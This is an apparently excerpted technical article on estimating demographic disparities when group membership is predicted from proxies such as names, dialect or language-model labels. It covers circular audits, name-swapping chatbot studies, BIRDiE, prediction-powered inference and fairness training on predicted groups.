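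Suppose a chatbot recognises 10% of its Black users as Black and never mistakes a White user for a Black one. It serves the users it recognises 10 points worse and treats everyone else alike. Grouping users by the chatbot's own labels gives a gap of 10 points, but the gap between Black and White users is 1 point. The 10-point gap correctly describes only how the chatbot treats users it takes to be Black. A circular audit can also miss a difference entirely. OLMo's labels would have put none of the AAVE users in a Black group, even though the dialect affected its advice more than any other model's.

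Labels from another company's model avoid the most direct form of circularity, but they may still err in the same direction as the first model's. In Dasanaike's main test, all six language models, from several companies, correctly labelled a smaller share of Black voters than of White voters in both Florida and North Carolina.

### Predicting from a separate text

An auditor can also predict the attribute from information the scoring system was never given, such as a name or another piece of writing. This works less well if people write in the same style everywhere. Suppose the employer's auditor labels applicants from their emails to the recruiter, and 80% of applicants write those emails in the same style as their applications. The measured gap then falls from 20 points to 12, still three times the true gap.

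*Proximal Causal Inference with Text Data* (Chen, Bhattacharya and Keith, 2024) uses two separate texts to adjust for an unrecorded attribute. Its example compares two stroke drugs when an irregular heartbeat, missing from the data, affects both doctors' choice of drug and patients' recovery. One language model predicts the condition from one set of notes, giving a proxy $W$, and another predicts it from different notes, giving a proxy $Z$. Both sets must date from before the treatment, because later notes may reflect its results.

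Both proxies must contain some information about the attribute. The method also assumes that, among people with the same true attribute and the same recorded characteristics:

- $W$ and $Z$ are unrelated to each other.
- $W$ is unrelated to the treatment.
- $Z$ is unrelated to the outcome, once the treatment is also taken into account.

Two predictions from the same text violate the first condition, because one misleading phrase can cause the same error in both. With separate texts, the analyst regresses $W$ on $Z$, the treatment, and the recorded characteristics, then uses the predicted values in place of $W$ in a second regression to estimate the treatment's effect on the outcome. In a simulation where the true effect was 1.3, separate texts gave estimates of 1.30 and 1.34. Using one text for both proxies gave 1.41 and 1.43, with confidence intervals that did not contain the true value.

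The analyst cannot confirm these assumptions without the missing attribute, but can use an odds ratio to look for serious violations. After adjusting for recorded characteristics, the analyst divides the odds that $W$ is "yes" when $Z$ is "yes" by the same odds when $Z$ is "no". A ratio near 1 suggests that at least one proxy is uninformative. A very high ratio suggests that the texts have something in common besides the attribute. In their experiments, the researchers went ahead only if the ratio's whole 95% confidence interval lay between 1 and 2.

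They tried this on real hospital notes with simulated treatments and outcomes. Heart failure predicted from heart-scan and nursing notes passed the check, with an interval of 1.15 to 1.38, and the estimated effect was close to the truth. Coronary artery disease predicted from radiology and nursing notes failed, with an interval of 2.05 to 2.66. Some of those patients had other illnesses, such as lung cancer, that influenced both sets of notes. Using one language model on both texts gave more biased estimates than using two, perhaps because the single model tended to make the same guess whatever the notes contained.

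The upper limit of 2 works only for weak proxies. If half of the people have the attribute and two proxies with independent errors are each right 70% of the time, the odds ratio is 1.9, just under the limit. If each is right 90% of the time, the odds ratio is about 21, so the test would reject two excellent proxies. The researchers let the analyst choose the limit, which requires some idea of how accurate the proxies are.

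The method adjusts for a hidden attribute but does not measure the gap between groups. If the errors in $W$ and $Z$ are unrelated to each other and to the outcome $Y$, the two proxies give

$$\frac{\text{Cov}(Z,Y)}{\text{Cov}(Z,W)} = \frac{\mu_B-\mu_A}{s+c-1},$$

where $s$ and $c$ are the sensitivity and specificity of $W$. This overstates the gap unless $W$ is perfect, and finding $s$ and $c$ takes a validation sample.

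### Swapping the name

Researchers can avoid predicting anyone's group by running an experiment that keeps the text the same and changes only a cue that signals a group, such as a name. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) did this at OpenAI in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*. OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, can store a user's name and use it in later conversations. The researchers took the opening messages of 1.1 million real chats and generated new answers as if users with different names had sent them. The study covered six models, two genders and four racial groups.

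GPT-4o then compared pairs of answers to the same message and judged whether giving one to a woman and the other to a man would reflect a harmful stereotype. Answers vary from one run to the next, so some pairs look stereotypical by chance. For example, a request for "ECE" project ideas can produce ideas about early childhood education or electrical engineering. The researchers therefore subtracted the rate of reversed stereotypes, such as engineering for the woman and education for the man, from the rate of stereotypical pairs.

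Every model had a net rate of harmful gender stereotypes below 0.1% in a random sample of chats. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate exceeded 2% when users asked for a story, while the other models' rates stayed below 1% on all 66 kinds of task. The researchers found no significant differences in answer quality by gender or race.

The grader, GPT-4o, was itself an OpenAI model. When the prompt revealed which answer had gone to which group, it labeled almost any difference a harmful stereotype, often even after the researchers swapped the groups. Hiding the groups reduced this problem. GPT-4o's ratings then correlated at 0.86 with average human ratings for gender, but only at 0.67 for Black–White comparisons and 0.34 for Hispanic–White ones. Eloundou and colleagues report that graders from other companies were not substantially better, but Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model reached 0.69 on the Hispanic–White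 comparisons.

Swapping names isolates the effect of the name because the rest of the message is identical. For the same reason, it can't detect differences that arise from what people write about or how they write, as the researchers acknowledge. In the job example, it would measure $d$, the points that the hiring system takes off for a woman's name, and miss the 4 points that women lose because more of them write informally. It also provides little information about users whose names the chatbot doesn't know, and ChatGPT had access to the user's name in only about 15% of chats.

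### Whether a cue stands for a group

A name-swapping experiment measures how a model responds to names. Treating the result as the model's response to a group requires construct validity, meaning that the experiment measures what it is supposed to measure. How the model receives a name can also matter. In OpenAI's study, harmful stereotypes were about twice as common when the name came from ChatGPT's memory as when it came from the user's written instructions.

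Tonneau and colleagues compared four kinds of cue for race: first names, AAVE, earlier conversations with Black or White users, and explicit statements such as "User is a Black male". They sent 14.8 million prompts to three models and measured how each cue changed the answers. Different lists of Black names had nearly identical effects, with a correlation of 0.99. The correlation between the effects of AAVE and those of the other Black cues averaged only 0.49. The choice of cue mattered more than the group. Answers to Black and White users with the same kind of cue had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.66 for the same group with different kinds of cue.

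This can change the conclusion of an audit. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least one cue showed Black users getting higher or more favourable answers than White users, while another showed the opposite. The same was true for gender. An audit using a single cue would have found a different direction from the majority of cues 32% of the time for the racial gap and 23% of the time for the gender gap. Many of these gaps were small, and with millions of prompts even a tiny difference can be statistically significant, so a reversal doesn't always mean a large difference in treatment.

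One reason for the disagreement is that models often fail to connect a cue with the intended group. GPT-5.2 identified Black users 99% of the time from explicit statements, between 9% and 36% of the time from names, depending on the list, and less than 2% of the time from earlier conversations. If a test using names finds no gap, the model may treat the groups equally, or it may rarely have inferred the group from the name. Cues also change other features of the requests. AAVE lowered their reading level and earlier conversations raised it, and reading level predicted the advice in all nine combinations. The researchers recommend testing several realistic cues and reporting each result separately.

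Medical audits have the same weakness. According to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), every earlier audit of how models assess pain stated the patient's race and sex. One of them tested GPT-4 and Gemini on 40 real cases, using every combination of race and sex, and found no effect on pain ratings or opioid recommendations. In real notes, the only cue is often a name, and models may respond differently to a name than to a stated race or sex.

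## Correcting the estimate or bounding it

An analyst who knows a proxy's error rates can make a simple correction to a gap measured with it. Otherwise, the analyst needs to know the true groups of some of the people, or to make an assumption that the data can't fully test.

### Known error rates

If the proxy's errors are unrelated to the outcome, dividing the measured gap by the retention factor gives the true gap. With the invented lender's first proxy, the measured gap was 14.1 points and the retention factor was 0.705, so the corrected gap is 14.1 / 0.705 = 20 points.

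With more than two groups, a matrix replaces the single factor. Let each row of $C$ give the true make-up of the people with one label, let $m$ list the average outcomes by label, and let $\mu$ list the true averages. Then

$$m = C\mu, \qquad \mu = C^{-1}m.$$

In the earlier example with three groups, the approval rates were 78%, 68% and 62% for people labelled White, Black and Hispanic. The equations are

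$$0.90w + 0.08b + 0.02h = 78, \qquad 0.40w + 0.60b = 68, \qquad 0.10w + 0.90h = 62.$$

The only solution is 80% for White applicants and 60% for both other groups, so the false gap between Black and Hispanic applicants disappears.

The correction also magnifies chance variation. In a sample of 1,000 people, where 20% belong to the group and a yes-or-no outcome splits about evenly, the standard error of the gap is 4.0 points when the true groups are known. After correction, it is 6.0 points for the good proxy in the earlier comparison (80% sensitivity, 90% specificity) and 14 points for the weak one (50% and 80%).

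A correction can be badly wrong if it uses error rates from another population. If an analyst uses the good proxy where the group's base rate is 2%, but takes the retention factor from a population where the base rate is 20%, a true 10-point gap would appear as 1.4 points and the correction would raise it only to 2.2. It is safer to take sensitivity and specificity from the other population and recalculate the factor with the local base rate. But sensitivity and specificity can also differ between populations, as Gemini's sensitivity for Asian voters did between Florida and North Carolina.

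Correcting with a single confusion matrix also fails when the proxy's errors are related to the outcome. In the earlier example, the members of group B whom the proxy missed did worse than the rest. The true gap was 5 points and the measured gap was −6.6. Dividing the measured gap by the retention factor gives −9.4, which is further from the truth.

The analyst can fix this with separate error rates for each outcome. Zhu and colleagues give the general formula. With two groups, if $\ell_y$ is the share of people with outcome $y$ whom the proxy labels B, and $s_y$ and $c_y$ are its sensitivity and specificity among them, the true share of B is

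$$q_y = \frac{\ell_y - (1-c_y)}{s_y + c_y - 1}.$$

The lender approved 790 applicants, and the proxy labelled 152 of them B, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. The formula gives a true share of 19%, or 150 people. Among the 210 refused applicants, the proxy labelled 28 B, with a sensitivity of 40% and the same specificity, so the formula gives 50 people. Group B therefore had 150 approvals out of 200 applicants, or 75%, and group A had 640 out of 800, or 80%.

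Researchers call estimating a group's share of a set of people quantification, and it doesn't require a good guess about any one person. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (Fabris, Esuli and colleagues, 2021) applies it separately to the people a system accepts and those it rejects, then combines the two shares to estimate the gap between groups. The paper shows that hard labels and weighted averages belong to a larger family of estimators. Other members of that family did better in five kinds of test, including ones where the population changed between the training data and the data under study. Two methods estimated gaps precisely but classified individuals poorly, which is useful to an operator that wants to measure a gap without being able to identify its users' groups.

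### Ads and missing labels

To test whether a platform's algorithm steers job ads by race, an auditor can run two ads at the same time for the same audience and compare who receives them. The auditor infers race before uploading the audience, and the platform reports only the total number of people each ad reached. In *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024) correct these totals using the inference's error rates among people whose race is known.

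Suppose that 60% of one ad's recipients and 50% of another's are Black. An inference method with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity would label 52% and 45% of them as Black. The auditor would see a difference of 7 points, and dividing it by 0.7 (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) gives the true difference of 10 points. This works if the method's error rates in the uploaded audience also hold among the recipients. They may not if the algorithm favours certain neighbourhoods and the race labels depend on addresses.

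In simulations by Imana and colleagues, audits that ignored inference errors missed real skew when the sample or the skew was small, but audits that corrected for those errors detected it. If an auditor divides the difference by 0.7 without also dividing its standard error by 0.7, the test will produce too many false positives.

Error rates for labelled people can't correct the estimate when a model leaves many people unlabelled. Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to infer the race of North Carolina voters. It labelled only 50.5% of White, Black, Hispanic and Asian voters, and 89.3% of those labels were right. That accuracy came partly from skipping hard names. The conventional classifier pyethnicity, trained on voter files, was right for 94.1% when restricted to its most confident predictions for the same number of voters.

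Haiku answered "Unknown" for 75% of Black voters, and those voters were older than average. White voters were 4.3 years older than Black voters on average, but Haiku's labels showed a gap of 10.3 years. Of the 6-year error, 4.4 years came from which voters Haiku labelled, so correct labels for the same people would not have removed that part.

Filling the blanks with pyethnicity's labels brought the estimated age gap to within about 0.1 years of the truth, but made the estimate of the gap in Democratic registration worse. The true registration gap was 53 points. Haiku's labels alone understated it by 19 points, and the combined labels understated it by 26. In a test on 200 voters, four differently worded prompts produced labels for between 1% and 82% of them, and the two with the highest coverage were right only about 60% of the time.

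### A random validation sample

If the analyst can learn the true groups of a random sample of people, no assumption about the proxy's errors is necessary. Prediction-powered inference, a method that machine-learning researchers introduced in 2023, combines such a sample with predictions for everyone else. *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (2026) traces the same idea to survey sampling in the 1970s and to work on missing data in the 1990s. It has three steps:

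1. Calculate the quantity for everyone, using the proxy.
2. In the validation sample, calculate it with the true groups and with the proxy, and take the difference.
3. Add that difference to the result for everyone.

Suppose the lender whose measured gap had the wrong sign has 100,000 applicants and asks a random 1,000 of them for their group. If the sample happens to mirror the population exactly, the calculation is:

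| Share of all applicants (%) | Proxy, everyone | Truth minus proxy, sample | Corrected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| In group B | 18.0 | +2.0 | 20.0 |
| In group B and approved | 15.2 | −0.2 | 15.0 |

Group B's approval rate is 15.0/20.0, or 75%. The lender approved 79.0% of all applicants, so group A's rate is 64.0/80.0, or 80%. The corrected gap is 5 points, which matches the true gap, even though the errors were related to the outcome.

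A real sample would not mirror the population exactly, and the proxy removes only part of the resulting error. Let $T$ be the quantity to average when the true groups are known, $P$ the version based on the proxy, and $\rho$ the correlation between them. The analyst has $n$ people with known groups and a much larger number, $N$, without. A general form of the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \bar T_n + w\,(\bar P_N - \bar P_n), \qquad \text{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{\text{Var}(T - wP)}{n}.$$

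The three steps above correspond to a weight, $w$, of 1. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes a tuned version that chooses $w$ to minimise the variance. The best weight is $\text{Cov}(T,P)/\text{Var}(P)$, which gives

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{\text{Var}(T)}{n}\,(1-\rho^2).$$

The table shows what this means for 1,000 people with known groups. The middle columns give the variance as a percentage of the variance without a proxy, assuming that $T$ and $P$ vary equally:

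| $\rho$ | Variance with weight 1 (%) | Variance with best weight (%) | 1,000 known groups are worth |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.30 | 140 | 91 | 1,100 |
| 0.50 | 100 | 75 | 1,330 |
| 0.65 | 70 | 58 | 1,730 |
| 0.90 | 20 | 19 | 5,260 |

A weak proxy therefore does little harm in the tuned version, but it also reduces the variance only slightly. The variance falls by 9% at a correlation of 0.3 and by 42% at 0.65. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) proves that the best weight can't raise the variance above that of an estimate from the known groups alone. With a fixed weight of 1, however, a proxy with a correlation of 0.3 is worse than no proxy.

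*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) states the same result as a rule of thumb: a model that explains half of the variation in a quantity roughly halves the sample needed. Its formulas became unreliable with fewer than 20 labelled people. The saving also shrinks when there are few people whose group is unknown. It is at most $\rho^2/(1+n/N)$, according to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026). With 1,000 known groups ($n$) and only 2,000 unknown ones ($N$), a correlation ($\rho$) of 0.65 saves at most 28% instead of 42%.

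When the gap is small and the errors are unrelated to the outcome, $\rho$ is about the same as $r$, the correlation between the proxy and the true attribute. If the true group is known for 1,000 of 100,000 people, the good proxy would reduce the standard error of the gap from 4.0 points to 3.0, and the weak one would reduce it to 3.8. Dividing the good proxy's measured gap by its retention factor would give a standard error of about 0.8 points for a true gap of 10, including uncertainty about the factor. That correction uses all 100,000 outcomes, but it is wrong if the errors are related to the outcome.

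Battaglia, Christensen and colleagues (2024), in *Inference for Regression with Variables Generated by AI or Machine Learning*, use a validation sample to estimate the classifier's false-positive rate, then use that rate to correct both a regression estimate and its confidence interval. They designed the method for validation samples that are tiny compared with the full data. In a study of pay in online job ads, most of the uncorrected estimates fell outside the corrected intervals, even though the language model that labelled which jobs allowed remote work was highly accurate.

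The labelled records can also improve the proxy itself. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* combines them with census counts, separately for each outcome and place. Suppose a neighbourhood has 2,000 Black residents and 2,000 others, and the analyst scales these counts down to 20 and 20 so that they don't outweigh the labelled records. If 8 of 10 local Democrats with known race are Black, the estimated Black share of local Democrats becomes (20 + 8)/(40 + 10), or 56%. Where nobody's race is known, the estimate stays at the census figure.

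### Why the sample is hard to avoid

Without texts whose group is known, an analyst can't tell which of several plausible estimates to believe. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, had models label text for studies in finance and politics, then used the labels in regressions. Changing the model or the wording of the prompt changed the size of the estimates, their statistical significance and even their sign. High scores on standard tests do little to help researchers choose a model, because language models can do well on one task and badly on a similar one. Ludwig and colleagues conclude that researchers who use model labels this way have to collect validation data.

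The people in the sample must also be typical. If those who agree to state their race differ from those who refuse, the correction holds only for the volunteers. People can have unequal chances of being sampled if the analyst sets those chances and accounts for them. *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling* (2025) extends the method to such samples, and to cases where the model predicts an explanatory variable, such as race, instead of the outcome. An auditor could use this to ask more people in a small group to state their race.

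Collecting more answers doesn't help if the answers are unreliable. *Correcting Toward the Wrong Target* (2025) studies 10,489 television ads that people and language models labelled for features such as whether the ad told a story. The human raters often disagreed. Correcting the models' labels to match one noisy rater gives an estimate equal to the true effect multiplied by that rater's reliability. With a reliability of 0.8, a true effect of 10 is estimated as 8, however large the sample is. A second, independent rater can make it possible to recover the full effect. The same problem arises in audits that use observers' guesses about race when the question is about self-identified race.

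### An assumption about surnames

McCartan and colleagues developed Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation (BIRDiE), which does not require anyone's race to be known. It starts from BISG probabilities and assumes that, among people of the same race in the same place, surname is unrelated to the outcome. For example, among White voters in one county, people named Smith should be as likely to be Democrats as people named Thomas. Unlike weighting, BIRDiE allows race itself to affect the outcome.

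Under this assumption, the outcome rate for each surname in a place is a mixture of the racial groups' rates there:

$$P(Y \mid s, g) = \sum_r P(Y \mid r, g)\,P(r \mid s, g).$$

The data supply the left side and BISG supplies $P(r \mid s, g)$. Many surnames give many equations for a few unknown rates. Solving them directly by regression can give rates below 0% or above 100%, so BIRDiE uses a procedure that keeps them within range. The procedure estimates each group's rate, uses Bayes' rule to update each person's group probabilities from their own outcome, and repeats.

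The earlier lender has 200 applicants who each have a 60% chance of belonging to group B and 800 who each have a 10% chance. Weighting applicants by these probabilities gives estimated approval rates of 72% for B and 77% for A. Since B's estimated rate is lower, each refused applicant becomes slightly more likely to belong to B and each approved applicant slightly less likely. Recalculating the rates with the new probabilities gives 68.9% and 77.8%, so the gap grows from 5 points to 8.9. Repeatedly updating the probabilities and recalculating the rates eventually brings the gap to its true value of 20 points.

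In the North Carolina voter file, the Black–White party gap was 54.6 points. Weighting gave an estimate of 24.1 points, while BIRDiE gave 48.5. Across the comparisons of party registration by race, BIRDiE reduced the error by up to 84%.

Pipal and colleagues tested BIRDiE on 19,998 other voter records from the state. Hard labels from eight methods, including three language models, understated the Black–White party gap by 36% to 65%, and weighted averages understated it by 58% to 81%. BIRDiE came within 3 points of the true gap of 53 points with all three versions of BISG they tried, so the choice of estimator mattered more than the choice of classifier.

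BIRDiE can estimate one set of rates for the whole state or let them vary by county. With surname-only probabilities and a typical county sample of about 80 voters, the two versions that varied by county understated the gap by 9 and 12 points. With probabilities based on small census areas, every version came within 2.3 points of the true gap. An analyst can run several versions without knowing anyone's race. Large differences between them are a warning, but close agreement doesn't prove them right.

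Adding a language model's answers to the BISG probabilities raised the share of voters correctly labelled from 74.1% to between 77.9% and 79.4%. But BIRDiE's estimates of the party gap from the combined probabilities were off by 3.4 to 5.4 points, no more accurate than those from BISG alone. The language model had used the same surnames as BISG, so combining the two counted that evidence twice and made the probabilities overconfident.

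BIRDiE did less well on outcomes that vary with place. Dasanaike applied it without letting the outcome depend on location, which requires place as well as surname to be unrelated to the outcome within each race. The table gives the average error, in percentage points, over six comparisons with White voters for each outcome:

| Method | Frequent voting | Higher-income area | Democratic registration |
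|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BISG alone | 4.1 | 7.2 | 22.7 |
| BISG with BIRDiE | 3.1 | 7.0 | 5.4 |
| Gemini's labels | 1.9 | 2.4 | 10.8 |
| Classifier trained on Gemini's labels, with BIRDiE | 7.4 | 6.2 | 4.2 |

In Florida, BISG underestimated the Black–White gap in living in a higher-income area, and BIRDiE's correction overestimated it, at 40.0 points instead of 28.6. Fisher and colleagues suggest using surname-only probabilities when place directly affects the outcome, which avoids this error but makes the estimate less precise.

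The assumption about surnames also fails if decision-makers react to the name itself. Weighting is the better choice when a manager sees only paper applications and BISG uses all the information that influences the manager. The assumption can fail less obviously when one census category combines people of different national origins. For example, Asian Americans named Gupta and Asian Americans named Nguyen mostly have families from different countries and may have different incomes. McCartan and colleagues offer an adjustment that uses information on which names belong to which smaller groups.

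### Two estimates on either side of the truth

Weighted averages and regression on the same probabilities rely on different assumptions, and in some cases the true gap lies between them. Elzayn, Black and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features*, show when. Let $D$ be group B's average outcome minus group A's, $G$ true membership of B, and $p$ its calibrated probability. In large samples,

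$$D_{\text{weighted}} = D - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{Cov}(Y,G \mid p)]}{\text{Var}(G)}, \qquad D_{\text{regression}} = D + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{Cov}(Y,p \mid G)]}{\text{Var}(p)}.$$

The first covariance is positive if members of B have higher outcomes than members of A who have the same probability of being B. The second is positive if, within each true group, people with a higher probability of being B have higher outcomes. If both covariances have the same sign, the true value lies between the two estimates.

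Suppose the lender approves 80% of group A and 60% of group B among the 800 applicants with a 10% chance of being B. Among the 200 with a 60% chance, both rates are 5 points lower. Both patterns lower B's overall approval rate relative to A's. The true gap is 22.5 points, but weighting gives 7.5 and regression gives 30.

In Chen and colleagues' example of a lender serving two neighbourhoods, the weighting and regression estimates fail to bracket the true gap. Members of B did better than members of A in the same neighbourhood, but most members of B lived in the neighbourhood with worse outcomes. The covariances had opposite signs, so both methods overstated the gap.

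An analyst can check the signs in a sample of people whose groups are known. The sample doesn't have to be large enough to estimate the gap well, but if a covariance is close to zero, its sign may remain uncertain. In tests on voter and COMPAS data, the resulting ranges were up to 5.5 times narrower than those from earlier methods.

The approach grew out of a study of US tax audits. The Internal Revenue Service doesn't record taxpayers' race, so academic and government researchers used BISG to estimate race probabilities for all taxpayers, and matched some of them to voter files that contain self-reported race. They checked the conditions on the matched taxpayers, then used the BISG probabilities to estimate the racial difference in audit rates for everyone. If the relationship between race, name and audits is different for people who aren't registered to vote, the conditions may appear to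 hold in the matched group but fail for taxpayers as a whole.

### Three weak proxies

Zhu and colleagues show that the error rates of three proxies can be estimated without knowing anyone's true group. Each proxy must carry some information about the attribute, and the proxies' errors must be independent among people with the same true group and outcome. If one proxy then agrees with the other two more often than chance would explain, the true attribute must be the reason.

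With two groups, three hard labels can form eight patterns, such as A-A-B. The pattern frequencies must add up to 100%, so they provide seven independent equations. There are also seven unknowns: the base rate, and a sensitivity and a specificity for each proxy. Solving the equations separately for approved and refused applicants gives the error rates for each outcome, which can then be used to correct the gap. On the COMPAS data, the method worked with proxies that were only 68.85% accurate. The researchers prefer such weak proxies because accurate ones would expose people's private attributes.

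The result depends heavily on independence. If $r_{12}$ is the correlation between the first two proxies, and $r_{13}$ and $r_{23}$ are defined in the same way, independent errors imply that the first proxy's correlation with the true attribute is

$$r_1 = \sqrt{\frac{r_{12}\,r_{13}}{r_{23}}}.$$

If three proxies each correlate at 0.5 with the true attribute and their errors are independent, they should correlate at 0.25 with one another, and the formula returns 0.5. If shared errors raise their correlations with one another to 0.6, the formula returns 0.77. The analyst would then think the proxies are much more accurate than they are and correct the gap too little.

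Language models trained on similar text make many of the same mistakes. The three models whose agreement Dasanaike measured were right for an average of 78.4% of North Carolina voters. If their errors were independent, any two of them should have agreed on at most about two-thirds of voters, but they agreed on 87.2%. Using a different kind of tool, such as pyethnicity, may not help if it reads the same names, because a Black voter named John Smith is hard for all of them to classify. In the test by Pipal and colleagues, among the names that the three language models labelled, the models were right for 88% to 98% of those pyethnicity got right, but for only 11% to 21% of those it got wrong.

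Proxies that use different evidence, such as a name, an address and a piece of writing, are more promising. Their errors could still be correlated, for example if Black people in mostly White neighbourhoods also write more like their neighbours.

### Choosing a repair

The right repair depends on what data the analyst has and which assumption is most believable for the outcome in question:

| Method | Data needed | Key assumption | Main failure |
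|---|---|---|---|
| Retention factor or confusion matrix | Error rates for this population | Errors unrelated to the outcome | Borrowed error rates; unlabelled people who differ from the rest |
| Quantification | Labelled people or error rates for each outcome | Error rates carry over when group shares change | The proxy behaves differently on the new population |
| Correction of ad totals | Totals for each ad and known error rates | Recipients have the same error rates as the target audience | Delivery depends on the evidence used to infer race |
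| Prediction-powered inference | Random sample with true groups | The sample is representative and its answers are right | Little gain from a weak proxy; volunteers who differ from refusers |
| BIRDiE | Calibrated probabilities and outcomes | Surname unrelated to the outcome, given race and place | Discrimination by name; differences by national origin |
| Weighted and regression estimates as a range | Calibrated probabilities and some true groups | The two covariances have the same sign | Opposite signs; a wide range |
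| Three weak proxies | Three labels for each person | Independent errors, given true group and outcome | Language models that make the same mistakes |

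## Training and adjusting systems on predicted groups

An operator that wants to close a gap between groups, but has no record of who belongs to which, has to act on predicted groups. It can rebalance its training data so that each predicted group counts equally, set a separate approval threshold for each group, or adjust scores until they are calibrated within each group. Even where the law allows these changes, they can affect the true groups differently from the predicted ones.

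Suppose the invented lender trains a credit model on its 1,000 applicants and gives the 180 people labelled B the same total weight as the 820 labelled A. Each person labelled B then counts about 4.6 times as much as each person labelled A. The 60 members of B whom the proxy mislabelled as A make up 30% of their group but carry only 9% of its weight, so the model learns about group B mostly from the members who were easiest to recognise.

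### Equal approval rates that leave a gap

With thresholds, the lender can make the measured gap disappear. It approved 644 of the 820 people labelled A and 116 of the 180 labelled B. It now lowers the threshold for people labelled B until it approves 25 more of them. If these approvals go to true members of A and B in proportion to their numbers among the people refused, 22 go to B and 3 to A:

| Approval rate (%) | Before | After |
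|---|---:|---:|
| Labelled A | 78.5 | 78.5 |
| Labelled B | 64.4 | 78.3 |
| Truly A | 80.0 | 80.4 |
| Truly B | 60.0 | 71.0 |

The gap measured with the proxy's labels falls from 14 points to almost nothing, but the true gap falls only from 20 points to 9.4. Checking the result with the same labels would not reveal the remaining gap. Before the change, the proxy's errors were unrelated to approval. Giving one label a lower threshold makes them related, because the lender now approves 76% of the correctly labelled members of B but still only 60% of those the proxy missed.

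The adjustment can even widen the true gap if the errors were already related to the outcome. In the earlier example where the missed members of B did worse than the rest, the true gap was 5 points in favour of A, but people labelled B had the higher approval rate. A lender that approved 54 more people labelled A to even out the rates would raise the true gap to about 6 points.

Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, prove that fairness across predicted groups does not guarantee fairness across the true groups. They give two counterexamples, both with two groups of equal size and a proxy that assigns everyone to their most probable group. In one, they adjust a score so that both predicted groups have the same distribution of scores, but 40% of one true group and 60% of the other score below 0.55.

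The other counterexample uses a formula designed for known groups. Half of each group scores above 0.625 when the formula is given the true groups, but only 25% of one group and 50% of the other do when it is given predicted groups.

They also tested this substitution on real data. In predictions of violent crime rates for 1,994 US communities, it gave a worse trade-off between accuracy and fairness than FairReg, an existing method for cases where the group is unknown. Their own method uses each person's group probability instead of a label. It matched or beat the alternatives on this dataset and on another dataset about law students, but it needs training data in which the groups are known.

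### When fairness carries over

Some kinds of proxy error do no harm. *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data* (Mozannar, Ohannessian and Srebro, 2020) considers people who report their group through a privacy mechanism that randomly replaces some true answers, so the errors are unrelated to people's other characteristics. If a model does not use the reported groups to make its predictions, its outcomes are exactly equal across the reported groups if and only if they are exactly equal across the true groups.

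Approximate equality between reported groups can leave a larger gap between the true groups. With two groups of equal size and a quarter of the answers flipped at random, the retention factor is 0.5, so a remaining gap of 2 points between reported groups means a true gap of 4. The guarantee also fails if the model uses the reported group, as the lender does when it sets thresholds by label. Errors in predictions from names are rarely random in this way.

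Group probabilities can work even when errors aren't random. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2022) prove in *Multiaccurate Proxies for Downstream Fairness* that if the probability of group membership takes into account every feature the decision model uses, weighting by it gives each group's true approval rate, whatever the model decides. The usual error in weighting can't arise, because people with the same features get the same decision whatever their group. In the counterexample with 40% and 60%, weighting by the correct probabilities would have given both figures.

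To compare error rates instead of approval rates, the analyst must also assume that, among people with the same features, the outcome being predicted, such as loan repayment, is unrelated to group. This is because whether a model was wrong about someone depends on what that person later did.

### A proxy built for a later model

Estimating the correct probability for every combination of features would take an enormous amount of data, so Diana and colleagues set a weaker requirement. In their setup, one organisation knows people's groups and trains a proxy, and a developer uses the proxy to train a model without seeing the groups. The developer wants the model to have equal error rates across groups.

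Let $G$ be 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else, let $\hat g$ be the proxy's value, and let $E_h$ be 1 for people about whom a model $h$ is wrong. The proxy is good enough if, for every model the developer might choose,

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\hat g\,E_h]}{\mathbb{E}[\hat g]} \approx \frac{\mathbb{E}[G\,E_h]}{\mathbb{E}[G]}.$$

This is a form of multiaccuracy, which means being right on average within each of many sets of people. A proxy can be multiaccurate even if it cannot classify any individual.

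Suppose 500 people live in a neighbourhood where 40% belong to group B and the rest to group A, and another 500 live in one where 10% belong to B. If only the neighbourhood is known, the most accurate classifier labels everyone A. It is right 75% of the time, but it leaves no one in group B to protect. A proxy could instead give each person a probability of belonging to B equal to their neighbourhood's share, 0.4 or 0.1. This doesn't establish which group any individual belongs to, but it can still give correct error rates for each group. If a model is wrong about 30% of people in the first neighbourhood and 10% in the second, regardless of group, the proxy correctly gives error rates of 26% for B and 18% for A.

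Diana and colleagues trained such a proxy with two competing algorithms. One searches for a model whose errors the proxy divides among the groups least accurately, and the other corrects the proxy. They tested the method on New York census data, using simple linear proxies and models, and compared it with hard labels from a logistic classifier.

Models that predicted whether someone earned over $50,000, with no tight fairness limit, had error rates about 5 percentage points apart for people under and over 40. A developer could use the trained proxy to bring this difference close to zero, but this raised the overall error rate from about 25% to just under 29%. Using people's true ages gave nearly the same result. With hard labels, the difference never fell below about 1 point.

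The results for race and sex were more mixed. For race, using the trained proxy led to about 0.3 points more disparity and 1 point more error than using true race, but it still did better than hard labels. For sex, hard labels produced the smallest disparity of any proxy, but with noticeably lower accuracy.

An ordinary linear regression, trained without the contest, often did nearly as well as the special proxy, so much of the benefit may come from using a number instead of a label. On some other tasks, the special proxy failed and the resulting models exceeded their fairness limits. The researchers could detect each of these failures during training, but they could not have detected one caused by a later change in the population. They recommend proxies only where collecting the attribute is impossible.

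### A limit on the hidden error

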